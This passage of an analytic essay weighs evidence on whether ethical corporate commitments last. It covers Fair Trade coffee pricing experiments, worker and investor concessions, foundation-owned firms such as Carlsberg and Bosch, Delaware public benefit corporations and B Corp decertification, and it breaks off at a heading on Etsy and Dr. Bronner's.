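Some of the best evidence on what shoppers will pay comes from 26 supermarkets in New England. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, worked with a grocery chain that sold coffee beans from bins. The Fair Trade programme guarantees farmers a minimum price and bans forced and child labour. Two of the chain's coffees already met the programme's standards, but shoppers could easily miss this. For four weeks, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on those two bins, while the other half used a same-sized label giving only the brand name. Then the stores swapped labels. Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

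In a second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound and put up a sign that linked the increase to Fair Trade. The more expensive coffee, a French roast, sold as well at $12.99 as it had at $11.99. The cheaper blend lost about 30% of its sales when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only coffee that still cost $10.99.

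The French roast result is striking because coffee drinkers usually respond strongly to price. In the chain's ordinary promotions, sales of a coffee rose by roughly 4% for every 1% off the price. If price rises work the same way, an 8% increase should have cut French roast sales by about a third. The estimated change in its sales is imprecise, but even the low end of the 90% confidence interval is a fall of only about 13%. Buyers of the cheaper blend, however, reacted to the price almost as they would have without the label.

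Even so, the experiment is better evidence about cheap restraint than about expensive restraint. Fair Trade farmers received 20 cents a pound above the market price, on coffee that sold for about $12 a pound, and most large American retailers absorbed the cost without charging extra. Some of the additional sales replaced sales of the same supplier's other coffees. Sales of a darker French roast without the label fell by 9%, and total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which could be chance. The experiment's four weeks were also too short to show whether shoppers would keep paying for years.

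People promise to pay much more for ethical goods in surveys than they do in practice. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 1999 survey in which 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. Yet in 2011 Americans spent less than $5 each on Fair Trade goods.

Companies find it hard to charge extra for ethical conduct partly because shoppers can't see it. Someone who drinks a cup of coffee learns how it tastes but not how the farmer lived. Economists call such a feature a credence attribute because buyers have to take it on trust even after using the product. A company that has spent money on better conditions can advertise them, but Hainmueller and colleagues point out that a rival can make the same claim without spending anything. If shoppers can't tell the two apart, the honest company can't collect its premium, and cheaper competitors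 may drive it out. An independent label helps to the extent that shoppers trust whoever awards it. B Corp certification is meant to provide the same assurance about a whole company.

Even with a label, the benefit often goes to people other than the buyer. People downstream of the dye works gain from its clean water whether or not they buy its cloth. In Kitzmueller and Shimshack's framework, people who care about a cause but don't buy the product contribute nothing, and each buyer has a reason to let others pay. The market therefore provides less of the good than all these people together would want. The taste for responsible firms that Frank describes explains why some shoppers pay anyway, but the experiment with the cheaper coffee suggests that many stop when the premium reaches a dollar a pound.

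The premium can also be negative. Dewatripont and Tirole distinguish responsible customers, who buy less from a supplier that behaves badly, from neutral customers and from irresponsible ones, who prefer the bad behaviour. A strict garage in New York loses drivers because it is strict, and the lost business adds to the cost that its staff and investors would have to cover.

### Employees

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited people for short jobs in two online labour markets. She told some of them, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility, and then recorded how much pay each person would accept. In the first experiment, the information lowered the average demand only marginally, but it had a clear effect on the best performers, who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have wanted over other workers. In the second,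 workers given the information bid 44% less for the same job.

That 44% is a poor guide to what a company could save on payroll. At the dye works it would mean saving $13.2 million a year, more than four times the cost of clean water. A freelancer who lowers a bid gives up part of the pay for one short job, while a permanent employee who took the same cut would have less money for rent every month. The two experiments also differ too much from each other to give a reliable figure for any particular firm.

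The more believable benefit is that firms get better staff for the same pay. In a large field experiment, Hedblom, Hickman and List found that socially oriented work attracted more applicants, and more productive ones. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* looked at companies that match their employees' gifts to charity, which makes each employee less tempted to leave the giving to colleagues. It found that these companies had higher labour productivity and were more likely to appear on a list of the 100 best American employers. But productive firms can more easily afford to match donations, so selection may explain some of the difference.

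A responsible employer might also save money because its staff cheat it less. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports a survey in which full-time American workers were less inclined to lie to an employer they thought of as responsible and said they would feel worse about doing so. But stated intentions are weak evidence of what people do at work, for the same reason that surveys of shoppers are weak evidence of what they buy.

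An article from Columbia Business School on Burbano's research suggests that workers may accept lower pay from a responsible firm because they see it as more trustworthy. If so, they are accepting less partly in exchange for better treatment for themselves, as in Frank's account, and an employer that is kind to strangers but harsh to its own staff would soon lose the wage saving. Burbano's workers had only the employer's word that it was responsible, so a less scrupulous employer could have sent the same message and might have received the same low bids, at least for one job. Permanent staff are harder to fool because they see how the company behaves every day, so the wage saving is probably more secure where people stay for years.

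### Investors

Kitzmueller and Shimshack reviewed the research in 2012 and found consistent evidence that responsible conduct pays through customers and through politics, for example by preventing a boycott or a stricter law. They found only limited evidence that workers or shareholders help to pay for it. Burbano's experiments have since strengthened the evidence on workers. The best figures on investors come from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies.

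In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) compared ordinary venture capital funds with impact funds, which aim for social or environmental benefits as well as profit. The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points less a year. This gap doesn't prove that investors gave up returns deliberately, since they may have chosen badly. The researchers therefore used investors' choices of funds to estimate how much expected return they were willing to give up, and found that it was 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. The estimate held up after they accounted for investors who expected different returns and for funds that turned some investors away.

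At face value, investors knowingly accepted more than half of the shortfall and did not expect the rest. If investors like these owned all of the dye works' $50 million of capital, a concession of 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points would be worth $1.25 million to $1.85 million a year. That would pay for roughly half of the clean water, more than any other contribution in the example.

Few companies can find enough investors willing to accept a lower return to hold all their shares. Dewatripont and Tirole treat this willingness as a reduction in an ethical firm's costs. The reduction lasts only as long as those investors, or others like them, hold the shares. Venture capital funds normally sell their stakes within about a decade, and the next owner may want the full market return. Like shoppers, investors in a fund have trouble checking whether companies behave as they claim, and they depend on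 the fund's managers to find out. A fund that calls itself an impact fund but invests like any other could attract the same investors.

### Is restraint that pays only strategy?

A sceptic may object that if customers, staff and investors repay the whole cost of a commitment, the firm has given up nothing and is only following a business strategy, like hotels that ask guests to reuse towels. Some scholars build this objection into their definitions. According to Kitzmueller and Shimshack, David Baron reserves the term "corporate social responsibility" for conduct with the right motive as well as the right results. Kitzmueller and Shimshack themselves consider only whether a firm does more than the law requires. People living downstream of a factory would probably agree with them, since the water is equally clean whatever the firm's motive.

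Frank's argument suggests another reply. The banana owner gets the apples only because the apple owner believes she will hand over her bananas even if she would gain by keeping both. If he knew that she decided each time by what she would gain, he would keep his apples. Likewise, a firm that keeps its word only when this is profitable can't benefit from the trust of anyone who understands how it decides. It can fake a conscience, or it can behave well to protect its reputation for as long as it expects enough future business. But its partners most need to trust it when it is about to close, or when a single betrayal would earn more than years of honest trade, and in those cases reputation gives it little reason to behave well.

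The objection does apply to much of the evidence, however. Any grocer would put a free label on a bin if it sold more coffee. A strategic firm and a committed one look alike while customers are paying. If the dye works' customers stopped paying their $1 million premium, a strategic owner would stop cleaning the water, while a committed owner would continue, lose $900,000 a year, and need large reserves or new backers to stay in business.

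## Companies owned by foundations

Even a committed owner will eventually die or sell. Some founders have tried to solve this problem by giving the company to a foundation, which has no heirs and usually has instructions not to sell. A foundation-owned company is a business whose controlling owner is a self-governing foundation with no owners of its own.

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg for 146 years, according to Schröder and Thomsen (2025) in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*. The drug maker Novo Nordisk, the German engineering company Bosch and India's Tata Group are also owned by foundations. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reports that such foundations are rare in Britain and the United States and most common in Denmark. Schroeder and Thomsen report in *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* that these foundations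 accounted for about 40% of the value of the Danish stock market at the end of 2020.

### How a founder gives a company away

The founder sets up a foundation, writes its charter and permanently donates enough shares to control the company. *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013) describes a foundation with no members or shareholders, whose directors may not share out profits among themselves, so none of them can get rich by selling the company. Directors usually choose their own successors, though the Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the board of Carlsberg's foundation. The company keeps the profits it needs and the rest can go to charity, which in Carlsberg's case includes scientific research. Some charters also let the founder's family draw part of the profits for up to two generations.

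The foundation can keep control without owning every share. It can hold a class of shares with full voting rights while the company sells the public another class with limited voting rights. Outsiders then supply capital and receive dividends, but they can't outvote the foundation.

A founder who cared mainly about charity would do better to let the foundation sell the company and spread the money over many investments, since an endowment held in a single business is risky. Thomsen and Hansmann infer that founders who insist on keeping control mainly want the company to survive and put charity second.

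### Why economists expected failure

In 1983 the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that a nonprofit running a business has two handicaps. It can't motivate the people in charge with a share of the profits, as a closely held company can. It also can't sell shares to raise money or spread its risk among many owners, as a company open to outside investors can.

The foundation's directors receive a flat fee however well the company does, and they are hard to remove. At an ordinary listed company, a chief executive who lets costs rise may face a hostile bidder or a shareholder revolt. At Carlsberg, a bidder could buy every share the foundation doesn't own and still be outvoted. If Fama and Jensen are right, foundation control adds to the company's costs, on top of the cost of whatever promise it protects.

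Thomsen and Hansmann doubt that foundation directors work hard in the hope of a better job later, because the average member of a Danish foundation board is 64, ten years older than the average director of an investor-owned company. They think it more likely that directors come to see themselves as the company's owners and take pride in meeting the founder's standard. This seems to work best when the foundation keeps some distance from the company, for example when few people sit on both boards.

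Foundation-owned companies may also gain trust, much as Robert Frank supposed. Customers and staff have less to fear from an owner who can't keep the profits from cheating them. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had a particular advantage in the life sciences, where buyers have trouble judging quality.

### How long the Danish companies last

Denmark has enough of these companies for a statistical comparison. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. It excludes financial firms and companies with assets below 1 million kroner (about €130,000). The foundation-owned companies were much larger, with 817 employees on average against 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, industry and profitability, and made separate comparisons with large firms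 and with family firms. They counted a company as a family firm if a family held at least 5% of it.

| Foundation-owned companies, after adjustment | Compared with all other firms | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of closing in a given year | 36% lower | 29% lower, but this could be chance |
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 percentage points less | 2.6 percentage points less |
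| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 11 percentage points higher | 6 percentage points higher |
| Top managers leaving in a year, if the previous year made no loss | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer |

"Closing" here includes bankruptcy and mergers in which the company disappears. Among firms with at least 100 employees, the difference was larger, with odds of closing about 58% lower under foundation ownership. The comparison with family firms is too imprecise to show whether foundations do better than families or about the same. Companies may survive because they have a patient owner, whether that is a foundation or a family.

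Thomsen and colleagues also estimated that about 30% of foundation-owned companies survived past age 40, compared with 10% of the others. This comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership, because a founder might typically donate the company to a foundation about thirty years after starting it, and a company that failed after five years never had the chance to become foundation-owned.

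A fairer comparison includes only companies that had already reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies and 80% of the others had disappeared. At a constant annual rate, that is a hazard of about 1.2% a year for the foundation-owned companies and 5.2% for the others. The higher figure is close to the one Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed North American firms. Even this comparison doesn't adjust for size, though, and bigger companies close less often regardless of who owns them.

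Financial caution is probably part of the explanation. Before any adjustment, owners' capital made up 52% of assets at the foundation-owned companies and 42% at the others. Companies with less debt can survive more bad years, as Dutta and Radner's work on cash reserves would predict.

Manager turnover is evidence that the boards of foundation-owned companies don't passively tolerate failure. Managers at these companies normally stayed longer, but after a loss-making year this difference disappeared, and more of them left than at family firms in the same position. Thomsen and colleagues couldn't tell who had resigned and who had been dismissed. They suggest that it is easier for a foundation to replace a manager than for a family owner to replace himself or a relative.

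### Profit and growth

Thomsen and Hansmann compared 121 Danish foundation-owned companies with listed companies across the Nordic countries. Against the full sample, the foundation-owned companies earned a return on assets about four percentage points higher. But when the researchers paired each company with the one closest in size in the same industry, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant among listed companies. Some of the pairs were poor matches. Carlsberg was paired with a much smaller Finnish brewery, and the shipping group Maersk had no convincing match.

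In every comparison, foundation-owned companies' returns varied less from year to year. Their sales also grew more slowly, although that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for size, industry and other factors. A foundation that must keep most of the votes can sell only a limited number of shares, so its company may have to pass up good investments.

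Passing up worthwhile investments could even make the company look more profitable. Suppose a brewer can build three plants at $10 million each, which would return 20%, 12% and 8%, and capital costs it 5%. An ordinary brewer builds all three and earns an average of 13.3%, while a foundation-owned one that can afford only the best plant earns 20%. After the cost of capital, however, the ordinary brewer makes $2.5 million a year and the foundation-owned one $1.5 million. Thomsen and Hansmann checked for this and found that the most profitable foundation-owned companies had plenty of capital of their own, the opposite of what a shortage of money would produce. Still, a company whose rivals can raise money freely may slowly lose market share, as the clean dye works did.

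Schröder and Thomsen later studied a wider sample of 296 listed companies in many countries between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned ones had a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than family and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. By contrast, *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* describes the financial performance of foundation-owned firms as somewhat weak compared with that of matching family firms. The findings also conflict on whether outside shareholders help. Thomsen and Hansmann reported better results at listed foundation-owned companies, while Schröder and Thomsen found the unlisted ones about 3.4 percentage points more profitable.

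Most of this research comes from Copenhagen Business School, and enterprise foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, have helped fund it. The funding is no reason to dismiss the results, but they would be more convincing if researchers without such funding replicated them. For now, they are strong evidence against the prediction that these companies must be badly run, but much weaker evidence that foundation ownership makes a company better.

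### Successful founders and favourable taxes

Hardly anyone sets up a foundation to own a failing business, so the selection effect is strong. Thomsen and colleagues accept that founders may choose a foundation because their companies already plan for the long run.

Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their study had held their shares for 44 years on average, and that no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. They add that unusually high profits normally fade within about five years, yet they saw no lasting decline in these companies' profits. But that average largely describes foundations that still controlled a company. A foundation whose company was sold decades ago or went bankrupt would not have appeared among them, and the remaining companies could look steady for that reason alone.

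They also found that the same company was more profitable when charitable foundations held a larger share of it. Comparing each company with itself accounts for fixed differences between companies, such as a good brand, but foundations may be more willing to buy shares, or less willing to part with them, when business is going well.

Taxes influenced which founders gave their companies to foundations. Until recently, a founder who gave his shares to a foundation avoided estate tax on them, and in some countries running the company well counted as enough of a public benefit to qualify for the exemption. Founders with the most valuable companies presumably had the most to gain, so the exemption probably attracted firms that were already large and profitable. It can't explain their later success, because foundation-owned companies pay corporate tax like any other.

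Some Danish savings banks came under foundation ownership by law rather than by a founder's choice, which is rare. The law split each one into an ordinary bank and a foundation that held a controlling share of it. Some of these banks took excessive risks and failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and critics partly blamed the foundations for not acting like owners. Thomsen and Hansmann conclude that foundation ownership alone isn't enough to make a company perform well. The main studies leave out financial firms, so their figures on profit and survival don't include these failures.

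### Keeping the company and keeping the promise

Foundations have been effective at keeping ownership in place. Among the 121 companies Thomsen and Hansmann studied, only one foundation gave up its stake over roughly five years, a rate of less than 0.2% a year.

Foundations commonly controlled companies in the United States until 1969, when Congress changed the tax rules. Thomsen and colleagues describe heavy fines for a foundation with a controlling interest of 20% or more in a business, and this form of ownership has almost disappeared there as a result. A founder's charter could stop the directors from selling the company, but it couldn't protect them from a penalty for refusing to sell. The rules push charities to spread their investments, and defenders of the rules have argued that foundations make poor owners of industrial firms. In Europe, by contrast, Sanders, Thomsen and Ørberg (2026)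 present a model law that would help countries to recognise foundations as business owners.

A less drastic way for a company to raise capital is to sell new shares with limited voting rights, which leaves the foundation with a majority of the votes but a smaller part of the business. Thomsen and Hansmann warn that this can have drawbacks if the foundation's share of the votes far exceeds its share of the capital.

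Foundation ownership does not guarantee any particular conduct. Suppose the owner of the clean dye works gives it to a foundation whose charter requires only that the works stay independent and support local schools. A later board could stop cleaning the water, which raised profit by $400,000 a year in the earlier example, and give all of that money to the schools. The foundation would still own the works, but the works would be polluting the river.

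The authorities would be unlikely to step in. European governments supervise these foundations and can replace a board in extreme cases, but according to Thomsen and Hansmann they virtually never challenge a business decision unless a director has a conflict of interest. If the founder wants the commitment to clean water to outlast him, he should write it into the charter, so that a supervisor can at least check the company's conduct against it. Whether a commitment is written into the charter also matters for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI developer OpenAI.

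Foundation-owned companies seem to behave somewhat better on average. Schroeder and Thomsen compared 57 of them with 121 other listed companies in 28 countries, using scores from 0 to 100 for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. After adjustment, the foundation-owned companies scored about 10 points higher than similar family firms, mostly because of their social record, but no higher than similar investor-owned companies. The published version, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), is more favourable and reports that they scored higher than the matched companies in general. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the difference at 7.7 to 8.3 points.

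ESG scores depend partly on what a company chooses to disclose, so the working paper's physical measures are useful. The foundation-owned companies emitted less carbon dioxide per unit of revenue and had fewer staff injuries. Selection could explain this too, since a founder with a social conscience may be more likely to create a foundation.

The financial crisis of 2008 is a better test because it put every company under pressure at once. Thomsen reports that many conventional firms cut back their ESG activities while foundation-owned firms maintained theirs. Schröder and Thomsen also found that foundation-owned firms shed fewer employees, although the estimate is only weakly significant. This suggests that an owner who doesn't need quick profits can keep spending on good conduct through a bad year. But a company can keep its overall ESG score steady while dropping a costly rule and improving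 on something cheaper.

Bosch's conduct has been uneven, though its foundation kept control throughout. With no outside investors pressing for quarterly results, the company invested in greener technology decades before it was fashionable and accepted lower short-term profits. But it was also a supplier involved in the Volkswagen diesel scandal.

### Patagonia since 2022

Patagonia used a trust and a nonprofit to do what a European founder would do with one foundation. It has also gone further than most companies in writing down its purpose. Patagonia's *Work in Progress Report* (2025) says its legal charter includes the aim of saving "our home planet", and Patagonia (2025) claims the new ownership will keep it bound to that aim indefinitely.

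Patagonia has stayed in business for the three years since its ownership changed, and money has reached its new owner, but three years is too short to show whether the arrangement can last indefinitely. SGB Media reports sales of $1.47 billion in the year to April 2025. According to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*, the company had paid the Holdfast Collective more than $180 million by late 2025, about 6% of the $3 billion at which Fortune valued the collective's stake in 2022. Just Style reports that Patagonia cut 41 jobs, about 1% of its workforce, in a reorganisation as demand slowed and competition grew.

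Saving the planet is too broad an aim to settle which fabrics to use or how much to pay a supplier. Patagonia's older practice of giving away 1% of its sales, which dates from 1985, is much easier to check. On last year's sales it comes to $14.7 million, and the company owes it even in a year without profit. The payments to Holdfast are larger but less certain. A board that wanted to expand the company could reinvest nearly all the profit and reduce those payments to almost nothing, without selling a share or changing the charter.

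## Benefit corporations and certified B Corps

Few founders will give their company away. A less drastic way to bind a company to a purpose is to make it a benefit corporation, with a public purpose in its charter, or to earn B Corp certification from B Lab. Patagonia has done both. People often confuse the two, but many companies have only one status.

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and forty-two states had some version of it by the end of 2023 (Dammann 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). Delaware's version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), dates from 2013 and matters most because every PBC that had sold shares to the public was incorporated there. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI also use the form.

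### What Delaware law requires

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to identify it as one and name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or causes other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became a PBC in 2021 to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs where it operates. A profitable software company would probably do both anyway, so Veeva's success since then is weak evidence of whether costly commitments last.

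The directors must balance this benefit against profit and the interests of the people the company affects, but the law doesn't set how much weight each should have. Suppose the dye works from the earlier examples becomes a PBC and names clean rivers as its benefit. Its board could spend the full $3 million a year on cleaning its waste water, or spend $500,000 on a partial filter and leave the rest to the shareholders. Either choice would probably be lawful. The directors only have to be well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and avoid a choice so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The form therefore lets directors sacrifice profit but hardly ever requires them to.

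At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the facts about how well it has done. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. Companies may not take even this duty very seriously. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, cite a 2015 study by J. Haskell Murray, who found that only 8% of a sample of benefit corporations had produced a benefit report. The four state laws that Murray examined set no explicit penalty for failing to produce one.

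Dammann points out that even shareholders with a large enough stake to sue over the balancing duty may have no damages to claim, because they often lose no money when a company neglects its public benefit.

A PBC can become an ordinary company again if its board passes a resolution and the holders of a majority of its outstanding shares vote for the change. The board is a weak barrier because the shareholders elect it. Dammann describes how a takeover could end the commitment. A PBC that gives up a lot of profit attracts buyers, one of whom could buy a controlling stake, vote the purpose out of the charter, stop the spending and resell the company for more than it paid. PBC status would delay the dye works' profit-minded buyer only until the next shareholder vote.

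Delaware once made it much harder for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation. The original act required the holders of 90% of the shares to agree, and it gave shareholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court set a fair price at which the company must buy their shares. The legislature lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Veeva became the first listed company to convert soon after the 2020 change.

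### How listed companies protect the purpose

A company can make its purpose harder to remove by adding protections to its charter. To find out how many do, Dammann read the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet acquired a business. He also compared each of seventeen of these charters with those of twenty ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been listed for as long.

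| Protection in the charter | Listed PBCs that have it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| More than a simple majority needed to change or drop the purpose | 4 |
| Shares with unequal votes, which usually keep founders in control | 9 |
| At least one of these two | 11 |
| Any provision that makes it easier for shareholders to sue | 0 |

Of the fifteen companies that let a simple majority change the purpose, thirteen required a larger majority to change some other part of the charter, so the lawyers who drafted these charters knew how to demand one. PBCs also gave their directors about the same protection from shareholder pressure as ordinary companies did. On a scale of six common protections, such as electing only some of the directors each year, PBCs averaged 5.06 and ordinary companies 5.00.

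Dammann counts unequal voting shares as a protection because they let founders outvote investors who want more profit. He adds that they work only while the founders still believe in the purpose. Allbirds has since illustrated this limit, because its insiders could meet the two-thirds vote required to remove its purpose on their own. For a purpose to outlast its founders, removing it would have to require votes from people who don't answer to them.

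Twelve of the nineteen companies also held B Lab certification, either directly or through a subsidiary. Despite his figures on charters, Dammann is hopeful, because listed PBCs were new, most of their law firms had taken only one of them public, and the more experienced law firms tended to write stronger protections. He therefore advises legislators to wait before tightening the law. This is reasonable for future charters, but it does little for companies already listed with weak ones, because strengthening a charter requires the consent of the shareholders whom the new clause would restrain.

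### Who invests

Investors who accept lower returns could help to pay for restraint, but they supply only a minority of the money in PBCs. Dorff and colleagues traced every Delaware PBC they could find with outside funding between 2013 and 2019. The 295 companies had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds. Ten of them took more than half of the money, led by the insurer Lemonade with $480 million.

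Most of the leading investors were conventional venture capital firms. Of the ten with the largest total deal value, only the Omidyar Network put social impact first. The others included Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. Dorff and colleagues suggest that such firms might accept a PBC because they think a public purpose attracts customers, because good start-ups are scarce, or because they expect the founders to treat the purpose as decoration. Consumer businesses made up about a third of the funded companies but received about half of the money, which fits the customer and decoration explanations equally well.

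PBCs also raised less at each stage than other companies backed by the same investors:

| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

The gap is small at the start and more than fourfold at the end. Investors may be limiting their risk in an unfamiliar legal form, or PBCs may be in businesses that need less money. If the legal form is the reason, a growing PBC has to compete against better-funded rivals, as do foundation-owned companies that can sell only some of their shares. It would then face an extra cost of capital, whereas the clean dye works had a saving.

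### Whether benefit corporations last as long as other firms

California's benefit corporation law took effect in January 2012, so the first companies formed under it are now old enough for a long-term comparison. In *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, Staples and Sharma (2026) followed the benefit corporations newly formed in California in 2012 and 2013 and a random sample of ordinary corporations formed there in the same years. They left out companies that had merged or changed legal form, and those that became inactive on the day they registered.

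| Still active | Benefit corporations | Ordinary corporations |
|---|---|---|
| In 2016 | 55 of 106 (51.9%) | 86 of 140 (61.4%) |
| In 2025 | 18 of 99 (18.2%) | 34 of 138 (24.6%) |

By 2025 the benefit corporations' survival rate was 6.5 percentage points lower than the others' (95% confidence interval from 16.9 points lower to 4.0 points higher). They were 0.74 times as likely to survive (interval from 0.44 to 1.23). Both intervals include no difference. If each group had closed at a steady rate, the hazard would have been about 13% a year for the benefit corporations and 11% for the others. Both rates are roughly double what Daepp and colleagues estimated for listed companies, as one would expect of start-ups.

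Staples and Sharma conclude that a social mission doesn't materially affect whether a start-up survives, but their sample is too small to support that. With groups of this size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is about 14 to 17 points, which would put the benefit corporations' survival rate at about 11% or 42%, against 25% for the others. If the true gap were the 6.5 points they observed, a study like theirs would miss it more than three times out of four. Detecting it reliably would take over 600 companies in each group. The results make a catastrophic effect unlikely and give no sign of a large benefit, but benefit corporations could still have a survival handicap that would matter a great deal to a founder.

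"Active" is also only a legal status. Some companies may keep trading after the state suspends them over unpaid taxes, and some registered companies may do no business. Staples and Sharma found that only two of the 105 companies that were inactive in 2016 were active again in 2025. A harder problem is that the comparison doesn't adjust for industry or starting capital, and founders who choose the benefit form may enter different industries or start with less money. Older companies that converted to the form survived much more often than either group of start-ups, but they had already survived the years when most companies fail.

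Among the companies that closed, half of the benefit corporations did so within 987 days and half of the ordinary ones within 1,031 days. This similarity gives little support to the idea that a social purpose gradually weakens a start-up. Most of these companies closed before a small yearly disadvantage, like the one in the dye works example, could have built up.

### Growth and profit after certification

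To earn B Lab's separate certification, a company answers questions about its governance, workers, community, environment and customers, and must score at least 80 out of 200 points. Annual fees range from $1,000 to more than $50,000, depending on revenue. For small firms, the work can cost more than the fee. *An Exploratory Analysis of B-Corp Decertification Patterns* (Peprah and Baker, 2025) reports that the process can take up to eight months. It also cites research by Simon Parker and colleagues, who found that certification slowed short-term growth, particularly at companies with fewer than ten employees or less than ten years old.

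Other research has produced different results. *The Role of B Corp Certification in Uncertain Times* (Podrecca, Cantele and Orzes, 2026) summarises earlier findings, drawing on several reviews, including one by Attanasio and colleagues (2025). Three studies found that B Corps' revenue grew faster than that of similar companies. Another found higher sales after certification but larger year-to-year swings, and two found a slowdown. Five found no significant effect on profitability, and one suggested a negative effect. Certification therefore seems to have little effect on profit, at least in normal times.

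Podrecca and colleagues studied Italian B Corps during the COVID-19 pandemic. They paired 87 of the 96 Italian companies certified by 2020 with uncertified companies in the same industry that had similar assets, profitability and turnover in 2019. Between 2019 and 2020, the change in the typical B Corp's return on assets was 1.35 percentage points better than its match's, and by 2021 the advantage had grown to 3.8 points. B Corps also had better sales growth in 2020, but by 2021 the difference could have been due to chance.

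These are encouraging results from a small sample. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check only for an advantage and so make one easier to find. With two-tailed tests, the profit results would still just pass the usual 5% threshold, but a third finding, that B Corps controlled their costs better in 2021, would not. Pairing companies on their 2019 accounts also can't rule out that B Corps had better managers or more loyal customers before they applied. Companies certified within a year of founding seemed to gain the most, perhaps because early commitment helps, or because their founders run them differently in other ways.

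The study also compares companies' accounts, so it has no 2021 data for companies that closed in 2020. B Lab itself reports that certified companies failed less often than others during the pandemic, but Staples and Sharma warn that stronger companies are more likely to become certified.

### Who gives up the certificate

Certificates expire, which makes them unusually useful for measuring how long commitments last. A company had to renew every two years until 2018 and every three years since then. Steiner, Faifman and colleagues (2025), in *Durability of the B Corp Certification*, assembled records of all 7,598 companies certified between 2007 and 2022. By the end of that period 1,849 of them, or 24%, no longer held a certificate. The researchers then looked up what had become of those companies:

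| Companies without a certificate at the end of 2022 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Still in business | 70% | 1,294 |
| Closed | 25% | 462 |
| Merged or substantially reorganised | 5% | 92 |

Nearly three times as many companies were still operating without their certification as had closed. Some of the closed companies may have given up certification years before they failed, so the true ratio of companies that outlasted their certification to those that did not could be higher.

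The 24% underestimates how many companies eventually leave, because so many had only just joined. The number of certified companies grew from 2,358 at the end of 2017 to 5,749 five years later, so well over half of the later total had joined during those five years. Suppose that 1,000 companies certify in 2015 and another 1,000 in 2021, and that 40% of each group will leave when their first certificate expires. By the end of 2022, 400 of the first group have left, but hardly any of the second, whose certificates run until 2024. If the two groups are pooled, 20% have left, half the true figure.

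Steiner and colleagues also report that decertification is declining and take this as a sign that the certificate is gaining legitimacy. The decline may be real, but so many companies have joined that one would appear even if members were just as likely to leave as before.

A fairer measure follows one group of companies over time. Peprah and Baker cite a 2021 study by Y. Kim, in which nearly 70% of the original B Corps were still certified after four or five certification cycles. If each cycle lasted about two years, around 4% of the remaining companies left each year, somewhat lower than the rate at which listed companies disappear. The first companies to join were probably among the most committed, so later ones may be less likely to stay. Kim also found that 65% of the companies that left did so after their first cycle, and 90% had left by the end of their second. The same surge in new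 members must explain part of this pattern, because recent members haven't been certified long enough to leave after a third cycle.

Researchers disagree about which companies leave B Corp certification and why. Steiner and colleagues found that younger companies were more likely to leave, and they describe leaving as a decision not to renew. Peprah and Baker emphasize company size and uneven performance more. They studied 4,195 companies, about a quarter of which had left. Companies with 10 to 49 employees were roughly 9 to 17 percentage points less likely to leave than those with no employees, after adjustment for industry and year of certification. None of the 48 companies with at least 1,000 employees had left. Companies that scored well in some areas and badly in others renewed less often than balanced ones.

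Peprah and Baker also argue that companies that leave after one or two certificates often can't reach 80 points again, while those that leave after three or more do so by choice. The evidence for this is weak. B Lab's data don't record why companies left, and among companies certified only once, those that left had started with higher scores than those that stayed. If failing the test were the main reason for leaving early, we would expect them to have started with lower scores. One estimate from the statistical model also implies that a third certificate cuts the chance of leaving by 168 percentage points, which is impossible, and its margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero.

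A company that gives up its certificate may keep its commitments and lose only the outside check on them. Peprah and Baker cite research on small organic farms that dropped their certification because of its cost but continued to farm organically. A company can also keep its certificate while dropping a costly practice, if it makes up the points elsewhere.

### Etsy and Dr. Bronner's

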